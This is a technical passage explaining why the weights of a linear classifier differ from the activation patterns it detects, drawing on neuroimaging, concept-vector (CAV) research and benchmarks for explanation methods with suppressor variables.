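The right quantity here is the covariance rather than the correlation, because the correlation also depends on how noisy each channel is. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in each of two channels, whose noise has standard deviations of 1 and 3. With labels of +1 and −1, both channels have a covariance of 1 with the label. Their correlations are 0.71 and 0.32, which would make the signal look much weaker in the noisier channel.

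### From the covariance to the class means

For a yes-or-no label, the covariance reduces to simple averages. Let *t* be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the two class means. The average of x*t* is πμ₊, because examples without the concept contribute nothing. The average of x is πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋, and the average of *t* is π. So

Cov(x, t) = πμ₊ − π(πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋) = π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

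The variance of *t* is π(1 − π), so dividing the covariance by the variance gives exactly μ₊ − μ₋. In the photograph example, the covariance with the label is 0.75 for neuron 1 and zero for neuron 2, so dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives (3, 0). Labels of +1 and −1 give half the difference, (1.5, 0), which points the same way.

The classifier therefore adds nothing to the pattern. Fitting LDA and converting its weights gives the difference between the two class means, which can be computed directly. Haufe and colleagues likewise note that, for brain data, least squares and LDA predict the label better than any single channel can, but their patterns contain no more information than a separate analysis of each channel.

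The class mean difference and the LDA direction maximise different quantities. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that, among directions of length one, the class mean difference maximises the product of the score's variance and its squared correlation with the label. For two equally large classes, that product is a quarter of the squared gap between the mean scores, so the class mean difference is the direction with the widest gap. LDA maximises the gap relative to the spread within the classes. In the Gaussian example, the direction (1, 0) has a gap of 3 and a within-class standard deviation of 1.01, a ratio of 3.0. The LDA direction, scaled to length one, has a smaller gap of 1.34, but its standard deviation is 0.29, so the ratio is 4.6.

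Fel and colleagues also state that the class mean difference recovers the direction in which the concept itself moves the activations, provided that everything else in the activations varies independently of the concept in the examples used for the estimate. Noise can be arbitrarily strong and correlated across neurons, but if a second property accompanies the label, the pattern will include that property too.

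### When the equivalence is approximate

Haufe and colleagues point out that the equivalence is no longer exact for classifiers with a penalty on the weights or a loss other than squared error. For ridge regression, the converted pattern is proportional to

Σx (Σx + λI)⁻¹ δ

where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction of the data with variance *v*, the formula multiplies the class mean difference by v/(v + λ). A light penalty leaves every direction almost unchanged. A heavy one shrinks the quiet directions much more than the loud ones, so the pattern leans towards the directions in which the data vary most.

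The penalty therefore has opposite effects on the two vectors. As λ grows, the filter approaches the class mean difference, while the pattern computed from that filter moves away from it. In the Gaussian example, both angles are measured from (1, 0):

| Penalty λ | Filter | Tilt of the filter | Tilt of its pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 0° |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° | 3° |
| 0.45 | (1, 0.5) | 27° | 4° |
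| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 5° |

The pattern's error is small here because the signal accounts for most of the variance in channel 1. If the class mean difference were 1 instead of 3, the error would be 13 degrees. An analyst with labels can avoid the error by computing the pattern directly from the class means.

Without a penalty, the best logistic regression fit satisfies Cov(x, p) = Cov(x, t), where *p* is the predicted probability. But the theorem uses the linear score, and because the probability is an S-shaped function of that score, Cov(x, score) can point in a different direction from Cov(x, p). The two directions match for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and plenty of data, because logistic regression then finds the same direction as LDA. For any method, the score and the label have the same covariance with every neuron when the scores on the training examples equal the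 labels exactly, which can happen when there are more neurons than examples.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the size of the discrepancy in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took hidden states from the models' step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They then fitted 150 penalised logistic classifiers to predict whether the direct answer was correct, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models.

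The converted patterns and the class mean differences had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 in both models. The median similarity between the weights and the patterns was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The approximation is therefore very close for these classifiers, but using the weights without conversion would give a very different vector. Since the patterns and the mean differences come from the same labelled states, their agreement does not show that either is the direction that produces right answers.

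The weights also varied more between fits than the patterns and mean differences did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each classifier five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and measured the similarity between the two least similar results. The median was 0.82 for LLaMA's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, against 0.99 for the patterns and the mean differences. Any two fits share three quarters of their training questions, so fits to wholly separate questions would probably be less similar.

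### When to fit a filter first

The conversion is most useful when the signal has no labels. Independent component analysis, for example, uses no labels and searches for filters whose outputs are statistically independent of one another. There are no class means to subtract, so the analyst can find out where a component appears only by converting its filter. Haufe and colleagues note that finding the filter first and then the pattern is also easier to compute than estimating patterns and signals together.

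When a method extracts as many factors as there are channels, there is no residual and the formula simplifies to the inverse of Wᵀ. In the heartbeat example, the filter (1, −1) extracts the signal and (0, 1) extracts the heartbeat. Inverting Wᵀ gives the patterns (1, 0) for the signal and (1, 1) for the heartbeat, which is how the two were originally mixed.

When there are fewer factors than channels, Wᵀ has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the wrong pattern. For a single filter, it only rescales the weights, so the Gaussian filter (1, 2) would become (0.2, 0.4), which is still tilted away from the signal pattern by the same angle.

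The choice between filter and pattern also arises with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite a neural network's activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues explain that the encoder acts as a filter, since it computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder acts as a pattern, since it writes the feature back into the activation. They recommend using the encoder's vector to detect a feature and the decoder's to specify it.

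The conversion also works in reverse. An analyst who knows the pattern, from a physical model or an earlier dataset, can compute the best filter for new data with different noise. If the noise covariance in the Gaussian example changes from −0.30 to +0.30, the pattern is still (1, 0), but the best filter becomes (1, −2). The old filter's correlation with the label falls from 0.92 to 0.67. Recomputing the filter from the known pattern and the new covariance restores the correlation to 0.92.

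### Pattern-CAVs as regressions

To compute a pattern-CAV, Pahde and colleagues model the activation vector as the label *t* times a vector *h* plus a constant vector, and choose *h* to minimise the squared error over all examples and neurons. This error is a sum over neurons, so the problem splits into a separate regression for each one. Each entry of *h* is the slope of one neuron's activation against the label, which is their covariance divided by the label's variance. A filter-CAV needs a single regression with all the neurons as joint inputs. Most versions also have a penalty to tune, whereas the basic pattern-CAV has no settings to tune.

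Regression on an extracted score also gives the theorem's pattern, because a least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with the predictor, which is the theorem's condition.

Because the pattern can be treated as a regression, an analyst who expects the concept to affect only a few neurons can add a penalty on the absolute size of the entries. If the label has a variance of one, the penalty moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets entries smaller than that amount to exactly zero. In the earlier three-channel lasso example, channel 1 carries the signal and the heartbeat, channel 2 the heartbeat alone, and channel 3 the signal at 0.4 times its strength plus noise. Regressing the channels on *s* gives the pattern (1, 0, 0.4), and the same penalty as before, 0.1, changes it to (0.9, 0, 0.3). The sparse pattern keeps both channels that carry the signal and leaves out the heartbeat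 channel, whereas the sparse filter, (0.8, −0.7, 0), included the heartbeat channel and dropped channel 3.

The label can also be graded, such as a brightness level. Each entry is then the average change in a neuron per step of the label, provided the relation is roughly linear. Pahde and colleagues leave non-binary labels to future work, so their evidence for pattern-CAVs does not cover graded labels.

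The regression can include several labels at once. Each label's pattern then describes how the activations change with that label while the others stay fixed, which matters if the labels are correlated. Regressing on the labels is safer than fitting several filters and converting them jointly. Suppose there are two unrelated labels, each with variance one and each appearing in its own channel, and the noise in the channels has variance one and covariance 0.5. Regression on the labels gives the correct patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Converting the two least-squares filters jointly with the theorem gives (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), each 14 degrees off, because the noise left in the two scores makes the scores correlated. Converting the filters one at a time avoids this error.

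### Rescaled and noisy activations

If an analyst multiplies one neuron's activations by γ, that entry of the pattern-CAV is also multiplied by γ, so the pattern changes in step with the signal. Pahde and colleagues prove this, but they describe the pattern-CAV as "invariant under feature scaling", which is slightly different. In the earlier rescaling example, the pattern follows the signal from (1, 1) to (10, 1), while the logistic regression weights go from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1).

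The rescaling does not change the dot product of the pattern with the gradient of the network's output. A gradient entry is a change in output per unit of activation, so multiplying the activation by γ multiplies the pattern entry by γ and divides the gradient entry by γ, and the two factors cancel. Suppose the gradient was (1, −1), so that the output did not respond to the signal (1, 1). After the rescaling, the gradient is (0.1, −1), and its product with the pattern, now (10, 1), is still 1 − 1 = 0. Its product with the filter, now (0.1, 1), was also zero but has become 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, which wrongly suggests that the output responds to the signal when only the units have changed.

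To return to the original units, analysts who standardise the activations before fitting have to divide each filter weight by its neuron's standard deviation, as Mehrafarin and Konstas do, and multiply each pattern entry by that standard deviation. A pattern left in standardised units is proportional to the neurons' correlations with the label, so it understates the signal in the noisier neurons.

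Pahde and colleagues prove that adding zero-mean noise to one neuron leaves the expected pattern unchanged if the noise is independent of the label, because the expected covariance between the noise and the label is then zero. The same noise would usually shift a filter's weight away from that neuron.

Noise still makes the estimate inaccurate in a finite sample. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons, each with independent noise of variance one, and the true difference between class means has length 3. With 30 examples per class, each entry of the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.26. Across 500 neurons, these errors form a vector of length about 5.8, almost twice as long as the true difference, so the estimated pattern would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.46 with the true one. With 1,000 examples per class, the similarity would rise to about 0.95.

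## Tests on brain recordings and on data with known signals

### A simulation with a known map

Haufe and colleagues tested filters and patterns on simulated recordings with a known signal and 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. A distractor appeared in the upper left corner, where it overlapped the signal, and in the upper right corner, where there was no signal.

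Each of 100 datasets contained 1,000 samples, mixed from 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% Gaussian noise. The covariance of the noise changed at random from one dataset to the next. The signal followed the class label, +1 or −1, with some random variation of its own. Haufe and colleagues fitted logistic regression without a penalty, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) and with a penalty on their squared size (L2). They chose the strength of the penalties by cross-validation, converted every filter into a pattern and measured how well each result correlated with the true map:

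| Weight vector | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns converted from the filters | 0.96–0.99 |

If the weights average about zero across the grid, these correlations are close to cosine similarities. In that case, the filter without a penalty is about 64 degrees from the true map, the best filter is about 41 degrees from it, and the patterns are within 16 degrees of it.

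The penalties helped, but all the filters still had large weights in the upper right corner. These weights were so stable across the datasets that they would have been significantly different from zero in a statistical test. An analyst who repeated the experiment would therefore have become more confident, wrongly, that the signal was in that corner.

Correlating each channel with the label found the signal in the lower left corner but understated it in the upper left, where the distractor adds noise. Covariance recovered the signal in both corners. Haufe and colleagues also ran independent component analysis, which uses no labels, on matching simulations. Again, the filter had large weights in the upper right and the pattern resembled the true map.

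The simulated data follow the linear forward model behind the pattern formula, so the high scores mainly confirm the algebra and show that 1,000 samples are enough for the formula to work. The plain covariance scored as well as the converted patterns, as the theory predicts. The filters scored badly, but how badly depends on the mixture, which had six times as much distractor as signal.

### Brain recordings without a known truth

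Haufe and colleagues had no true map for the real recordings, so they checked their results against physics and earlier findings. They used a five-minute electroencephalography (EEG) recording from 59 scalp electrodes, made while a person sat relaxed with closed eyes. They searched for filters whose outputs were concentrated in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second), which is strong at rest, and kept the five with the clearest peaks.

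Current from a small patch of brain spreads through the head and produces a smooth map on the scalp that a physical model can predict. Haufe and colleagues searched for the single source whose predicted map best matched each pattern and each filter. The predicted maps correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. The sources fitted to the patterns lay in central and occipital areas, where earlier studies had located the resting rhythms of the motor and visual systems. The filters had their largest weights over central areas, even for components that came from the back of the head. The sources fitted to the filters lay at the very surface of the brain, and would have been placed in the skull or skin if the search had included those.

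The poor fit of the filters was predictable because a filter does not describe how current spreads. Haufe and colleagues call it conceptually wrong to fit a source to a filter. The good fit of the patterns is more informative, but it shows only that they are plausible. A pattern is a weighted sum of the covariances between electrodes, which are already smooth because of how current spreads, so even a badly chosen filter would tend to produce a smooth pattern. Converting random filters to patterns and fitting sources to them would show how much of the good fit comes from this smoothness. The agreement with known rhythms is harder to explain by smoothness, although it comes from one recording of one person.

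The third test combined functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, with recordings from an electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. Haufe and colleagues computed filters that made the two kinds of recording correlate as strongly as possible. The filters were roughly right, with large weights around the electrode and at a delay of about five seconds, which matched earlier work. Converting them to patterns gave a smoother, clearer picture that also showed a later dip in the blood-flow response at about 15 seconds, as other studies had reported.

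### Signal strength and sparsity

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples used to argue against interpreting weights were specific cases with a weak signal. They tested a wider range of cases with electrocorticography, which records from electrodes inside the skull. They took a five-minute resting recording from a patient with epilepsy, with 38 usable channels, and divided it into trials of an imaginary experiment with two conditions. They then added a one-second signal to the trials of one condition, which gave 60 trials with the signal and 56 without.

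They varied the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the background variation of a channel, and the number of channels with the signal from 2 to all 38, for 285 combinations. On each they trained an SVM and sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL), a classifier that groups the features by channel and tries to use few groups. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the weights and the added signal:

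| Classifier | Every channel and time point | One value per channel |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Sparse MKL | 0.58 | 0.72 |

False positives, meaning channels that ranked high without containing the signal, occurred only when the signal was weak. They rarely reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and widespread. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a proxy for the difference between conditions. They also found that testing each channel separately, the usual alternative to reading weights, gave false positives when the signal was strong.

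Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The SVM's values per channel are averages of the weights' absolute values, so they cannot show whether a sign is wrong, and two sets of non-negative numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. If the added signal were equally large in every channel that had it, a map with the same value everywhere would score about 0.69 on average across the 19 levels of sparsity. A score of 0.84 is moderately better than that, and 0.72 is barely better.

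The number of false positives also depends on how many channels have the signal. If 34 of the 38 channels have it, at most four of the top ten can be false positives, but if only two have it and every channel gets some weight, at least eight must be. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not publish results for converted patterns, so their study does not show whether patterns would have done better.

The type of classifier probably explains much of why they found that a strong signal helps, even though the tilt of LDA weights does not depend on signal strength. In the rotated-noise example, with the distractor at 45 degrees and σ² = 0.1, LDA weights tilt 40 degrees however strong the signal is. An SVM is instead trained to make the margin between the classes wide. When the classes are far apart, cancelling noise widens the margin only a little, while turning away from the signal narrows it a lot.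 With 100 examples per class, the direction with the widest expected margin tilts 33 degrees when the class means are 5 units apart, 21 degrees at 10 units and 2 degrees at 100 units.

Sparsity matters because classifiers distribute weight differently across channels. An SVM's penalty on squared weights tends to spread weight over many channels, and its weights matched the signal best when the signal was strong and widespread. Sparse MKL did best when the signal was strong and confined to few channels. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that typically only 2% to 20% of channels in the real recordings they describe respond selectively to a condition such as seeing a face, so the case that favours an SVM may be uncommon. They acknowledge that it is not straightforward to tell which case applies to a real problem. They also kept the spatial correlations of one patient's recording throughout, although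 those correlations determine how much noise a classifier can cancel.

### How reliable weights and patterns are

Later brain imaging studies looked at whether new data would produce the same map. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* (2024) summarises research on models that predict a person's traits from functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. The weights of these models often have moderate to low test–retest reliability, but Tian and Zalesky (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2023) found that converted weights were more reliable.

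The formulas suggest why this happens, although the 2024 paper calls it surprising. Along a direction in which the data have variance *v*, the sampling error in the class means is proportional to √v. LDA divides by *v*, so the error in the weights is proportional to 1/√v and is largest in the directions with the least variance. Converting the filter to a pattern multiplies by the covariance, which undoes the division. The language-model classifiers of Mehrafarin and Konstas also had unstable weights and stable patterns.

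Haufe and colleagues likewise found patterns much more stable than filters in their simulation. However, they changed the noise covariance between datasets, which changed the best filter, so part of the filters' variation was not error. They add that filters often differ considerably even between datasets from the same person in the same session, while patterns remain relatively stable. They therefore consider averaging patterns more justified than averaging filters.

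Converting weights has since become common in studies that compare brain maps. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health scores in childhood*, for instance, converts its models into maps of the connections among 419 brain regions. It gives head motion in the scanner as an example of a distractor that can make raw weights misleading. *Neuroanatomy Reflects Individual Variability in Impulsivity in Youth* converts its weights before computing cosine similarities between the brain maps for different measures of impulsivity.

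A reliable map can still be wrong, like the stable weights in the upper right corner of the simulation. Even a reliable and correct pattern can mislead someone who wants to know how the model works. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) demonstrates this with a model that predicts age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. One version of the model could use only a box around the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and another could use only one hemisphere. The converted maps did not show either restriction.

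This follows from the formula, which measures how each location varies with the model's score. Ageing affects both hemispheres, so tissue in the hemisphere the model doesn't use also varies with the predicted age. The pattern correctly shows where tissue varies with the predicted age, but only the filter shows which locations the model uses.

### Patterns inside deep networks

Each neuron in a deep network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights are a filter too. *Learning how to explain neural networks* gives a method for learning a pattern for every neuron. The method is meant to explain a prediction by tracing it back through the layers to the image's pixels.

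A neuron's weights alone do not determine the signal it detects. If the neuron has weights *w* and output y = wᵀx, almost any direction *u* gives a candidate signal, uy/(wᵀu), that would produce the same output. To compare candidates, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues subtract each one from the input and find the linear combination of the remainder that best predicts *y*. The quality score is one minus the resulting correlation, so it is high when the remainder contains little information about the output.

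The remainder has no covariance with *y* if the signal is *y* times the pattern from the single-filter formula of Haufe and colleagues, with the neuron's own output as the score. This calculation uses no human labels, so the result describes whatever the neuron detects, which may not be a concept that a person would name.

Most neurons then pass their output through a rectifier, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The exact size of a negative output is lost, so the neuron needs to cancel distractors only for the inputs that activate it. Inputs that activate it may also vary in a different direction from those that do not. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for each case. For positive outputs it is

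a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / wᵀ(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y])

where E₊ is an average over the inputs with a positive output and E is an average over all inputs. The pattern a₋ for the remaining inputs has the same form.

Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −1) and receives the inputs (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) equally often. Its outputs before the rectifier are 1, 3, −1 and −3. The single pattern is (0.5, −0.5), which splits the signal between the two channels. The two-part estimate gives a₊ = (1, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 varies when the neuron is active. For inactive inputs it gives a₋ = (0, −1). Subtracting the signal estimated with these two patterns from the inputs leaves nothing, whereas the single pattern leaves a remainder whose correlation with the rectified output is 0.41.

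Two explanation methods use these patterns. PatternNet runs the usual backward gradient calculation but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern, which produces an image of the detected signal. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the entry-by-entry product of weights and pattern to estimate how much each pixel's signal contributes to the output. In the heartbeat example, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so the product is (1, 0) and the heartbeat channel is assigned no contribution.

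Kindermans and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They learned the patterns from half of the training images, fitted the predictor for the quality score on the other half and measured the results on 50,000 new images. The neurons' weights captured some of the signal in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The learned patterns captured much more in every layer. The single and two-part estimates performed about equally well in almost all convolutional layers, and the two-part estimate was best in the densely connected layers at the end.

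A test of the whole network gave a more mixed result. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and blanked them out in order of estimated importance. The better the estimate, the faster the network's confidence in its original answer should fall. The two-part estimate did best by a large margin, and random order did worst. The single pattern did worse than the neurons' own weights, even though it had scored far higher when neurons were tested individually. Applying the linear correction to every neuron is therefore not enough for networks with rectifiers.

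Neither test had a known answer to check the results against. The quality score measures exactly what the patterns are designed to achieve. The blanking test measures the effect on the network, not the location of the signal. Wilming and colleagues' two-channel analysis shows that removing a suppressor also makes a model's predictions worse, so a method can score well on this kind of test by highlighting a suppressor.

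### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned the 64-channel simulation into a benchmark for explanation methods. They treated the grid as an 8 × 8 image, with the signal in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal levels. The signal made up between 0% and 8% of the mixture, and the rest was split equally between distractor and noise. They trained logistic regression models to tell the two classes apart, then used each explanation method to assign an importance to every pixel.

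A pixel counted as truly important only if its value depended statistically on the class. The main score was the AUC for ranking important pixels above unimportant ones. At the highest signal level, the results fell into three rough groups:

- The linear pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which tracks how a model's average output changes with one feature, came close to a perfect score.
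- SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features as if they were players sharing a prize, did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the layers.
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, stayed at about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the damage to the predictions.

Some methods, including LRP and permutation importance, gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which held only signal, than to the upper right corner, which held only distractor.

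The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate with a signal share of just 8%, partly because they cancelled the distractor, but their weights still highlighted the upper right corner. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the signal is strong in the individual channels, or that the weights show where the signal is.

The benchmark's definition of importance favours patterns because, in linear data like these, covariance with the class directly measures the dependence that the benchmark counts as correct. A researcher who wanted to know which pixels the model uses would have to count the upper right corner as important. Despite its high score, PatternNet gave nearly the same explanation for a single image as for the whole dataset, and that explanation barely resembled the image. This suggests that the explanation mostly reflects general statistics of the training data.

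The two-channel analysis by Wilming and colleagues gives exact formulas for many of the same methods. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients (which add up the gradient along a path from a blank input) and permutation importance all give the suppressor a non-zero importance when the noise in the two channels is correlated. The pattern, FIRM and PatternAttribution give it exactly zero. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.8, for example, the suppressor's permutation importance is about 26% of the signal channel's. The methods that give zero all use the statistics of the training data, while most of the others use only the model.

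*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In one task, the blocks have fixed positions and the class determines which block appears. In another, their positions and rotations vary. In the "exclusive or" (XOR) task, both blocks appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. A fourth task multiplies the blocks with the background instead of adding them. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so pixels just outside a block become suppressors.

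Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods on three types of model. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random importance scores or simple edge detectors, both of which ignore the model. Explanations could also differ greatly between models trained on the same task. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) has since combined these datasets, the linear benchmark and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions into a platform that scores new methods automatically.

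The class mean difference also fails on the XOR task. Within each class, every block is brighter half the time and darker half the time, so the two classes have the same mean at every pixel. A single pattern for the whole dataset would be blank, even though the blocks completely determine the class.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, deal with this by computing a separate pattern around each input. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

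1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, as LIME does. Its weights are a local filter.
2. Apply this filter to the training examples, giving more weight to examples that are close to the input.
3. Regress each feature on the resulting scores. The slopes, slightly reduced by a penalty, are the local pattern.

The penalised slope for each feature is Cov(x, ŷ) / (Var(ŷ) + λ), where ŷ is the score from the local filter and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, this is the single-filter formula with averages weighted towards the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues use the filter's scores instead of the true labels because a pattern fitted to the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

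They illustrate the method with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor *d*:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, so it uses x₃ only to remove the distractor. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), which makes the suppressor x₃ seem as important as x₁. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the data gives (1, 2, 0), so x₃ no longer seems important.

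This exact zero depends on using the covariance of the whole dataset, as Gjølbye and colleagues do in their derivation. Within a small neighbourhood, the features vary together less, and the local covariance approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave the filter unchanged. Suppose *d* has variance one and the training examples are weighted by a bell curve centred on the input, with a standard deviation of one. The pattern is then proportional to (0.58, 0.92, 0.17), so the suppressor is 29% as important as x₁. With a standard deviation of about 3.2, it is 7% as important. A narrow neighbourhood follows the model more closely but cancels suppressors less well.

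On the block images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task and when the blocks moved over independent noise. When they moved over smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. In another XOR experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse as the suppressors became stronger, while PatternLocal remained stable.

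In the second benchmark, a convolutional network classified artificial lesions in brain scans as regular or irregular. Each scan had three to five lesions. PatternLocal and LIME worked on small regions of similar pixels instead of single pixels. The table shows two error measures, both better when lower. "Distance" is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest distance in the image. "Outside" is the share of importance outside the lesions. The columns marked "top" count only importance above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

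| Method | Distance, all | Distance, top | Outside, all | Outside, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

When all importance values were counted, PatternLocal did barely better than LIME and clearly worse than integrated gradients. When only the top values were counted, PatternLocal had the smallest distance of all the methods. Integrated gradients still placed less importance outside the lesions on average, but the results varied greatly between images. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that counting only the top values is the more realistic test, since users tend to look only at the most important regions. Their claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods across the two benchmarks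 is too strong for these results.

The tuning may also have favoured PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods on validation images by comparing their explanations with the true answer. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one and several competitors had none. Users in practice don't have the true answer, so they would have to choose the neighbourhood and penalty in some other way.

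PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near each input, and it assumes that the same feature means roughly the same thing in all of them. Brain scans in a standard position meet this assumption fairly well, but in ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show an animal in one image and sky in another.

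## How closely each vector matches a known concept direction

In the benchmarks with block images and artificial lesions, the correct answer was known from the image itself. But a concept vector lies in activation space, where nobody knows in advance which neurons a concept will change. So Pahde and colleagues add a concept to an image, or replace that concept with something else, and record how the activation changes.

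### Three datasets with controlled concepts

Pahde and colleagues ran the test on three datasets:

- ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images and on no others.
- Pediatric Bone Age contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sort into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group, 92 to 137 months.
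- FunnyBirds is a program that draws synthetic birds from a choice of beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They generated ten classes with 500 training images and 100 test images each. One part defines each class, such as a particular yellow beak or red wing, and the other parts are random.

The timestamp and the brightness are artifacts that a network can learn to use as shortcuts for predicting "melanoma" or the age group. In FunnyBirds, the defining part is the only valid clue to the class, so an accurate network has to use it.

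The experiments used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them further on each dataset. Seven were convolutional networks: VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt50, ReXNet100, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNetV2. The experiments also covered two transformers, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer, but less extensively.

For each test image *i*, the reference direction is the difference between two activations:

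rᵢ = a(xᵢ with the concept) − a(xᵢ without it)

In ISIC2019, the two versions of each image differ only in the timestamp. In FunnyBirds, the second version has a different, randomly chosen beak, because a bird without a beak would be unlike anything in the data. The alignment of a concept vector is its cosine similarity with rᵢ, averaged over all the images. Pahde and colleagues also measured separability as the AUC of the scores along the vector.

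### Alignment and separability by layer

In VGG16, the pattern-CAV was significantly better aligned with the known concept direction than the SVM's filter-CAV in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, but the filter-CAV separated the examples better. Pahde and colleagues report the same trade-off in the other convolutional networks, and for filter-CAVs from lasso, ridge and logistic regression. They had tested only VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 in a February 2024 version, so the result held when they added more architectures.

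The poor alignment is not due to badly fitted classifiers. On FunnyBirds, most of the filter-CAVs classified more than 90% of unseen images correctly, and Pahde and colleagues had tuned the classifiers' settings on separate validation images.

A large tilt may improve separability only slightly. In the Gaussian example from the neuroimaging work, scores along the true direction, (1, 0), have an AUC of 0.98, while scores along the LDA weights, which are 63 degrees away, have an AUC of 0.9995. An analyst who chose between the two vectors by AUC would pick the tilted one and could not tell from the score that it was tilted.

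Pahde and colleagues also extended their two-dimensional simulation to 1,024 dimensions. The concept changes one dimension. They kept the rotated distractor and added 100 more along randomly chosen dimensions. The pattern-CAV stayed close to the true direction at every rotation, while the rotated noise pulled the SVM's vector away. As in the earlier calculation with 500 neurons, the pattern's accuracy depends on having enough data for the amount of noise.

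### Which neurons the vectors select

To see what the vectors contain, Pahde and colleagues picked the neurons with the largest entries, positive or negative. For each neuron, they found the images in which it mattered most to the network and cropped them to the most relevant region. For the timestamp, the top neurons in the pattern-CAV responded to timestamps, while some of those in the filter-CAVs responded to unrelated content. The pattern-CAV also had a larger share of its total weight in its top neurons.

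These pictures were selected and are not measurements, but they fit the theory. For example, a neuron that responds to skin texture could get a large weight as a suppressor.

Pahde and colleagues ran two further checks for the mechanisms behind the tilt in VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0. To check for feature scaling, they plotted each neuron's variance against the gap between the concept vector and the reference direction in that neuron. The gap grew with the variance for filter-CAVs but not for pattern-CAVs, as the rescaling argument predicts.

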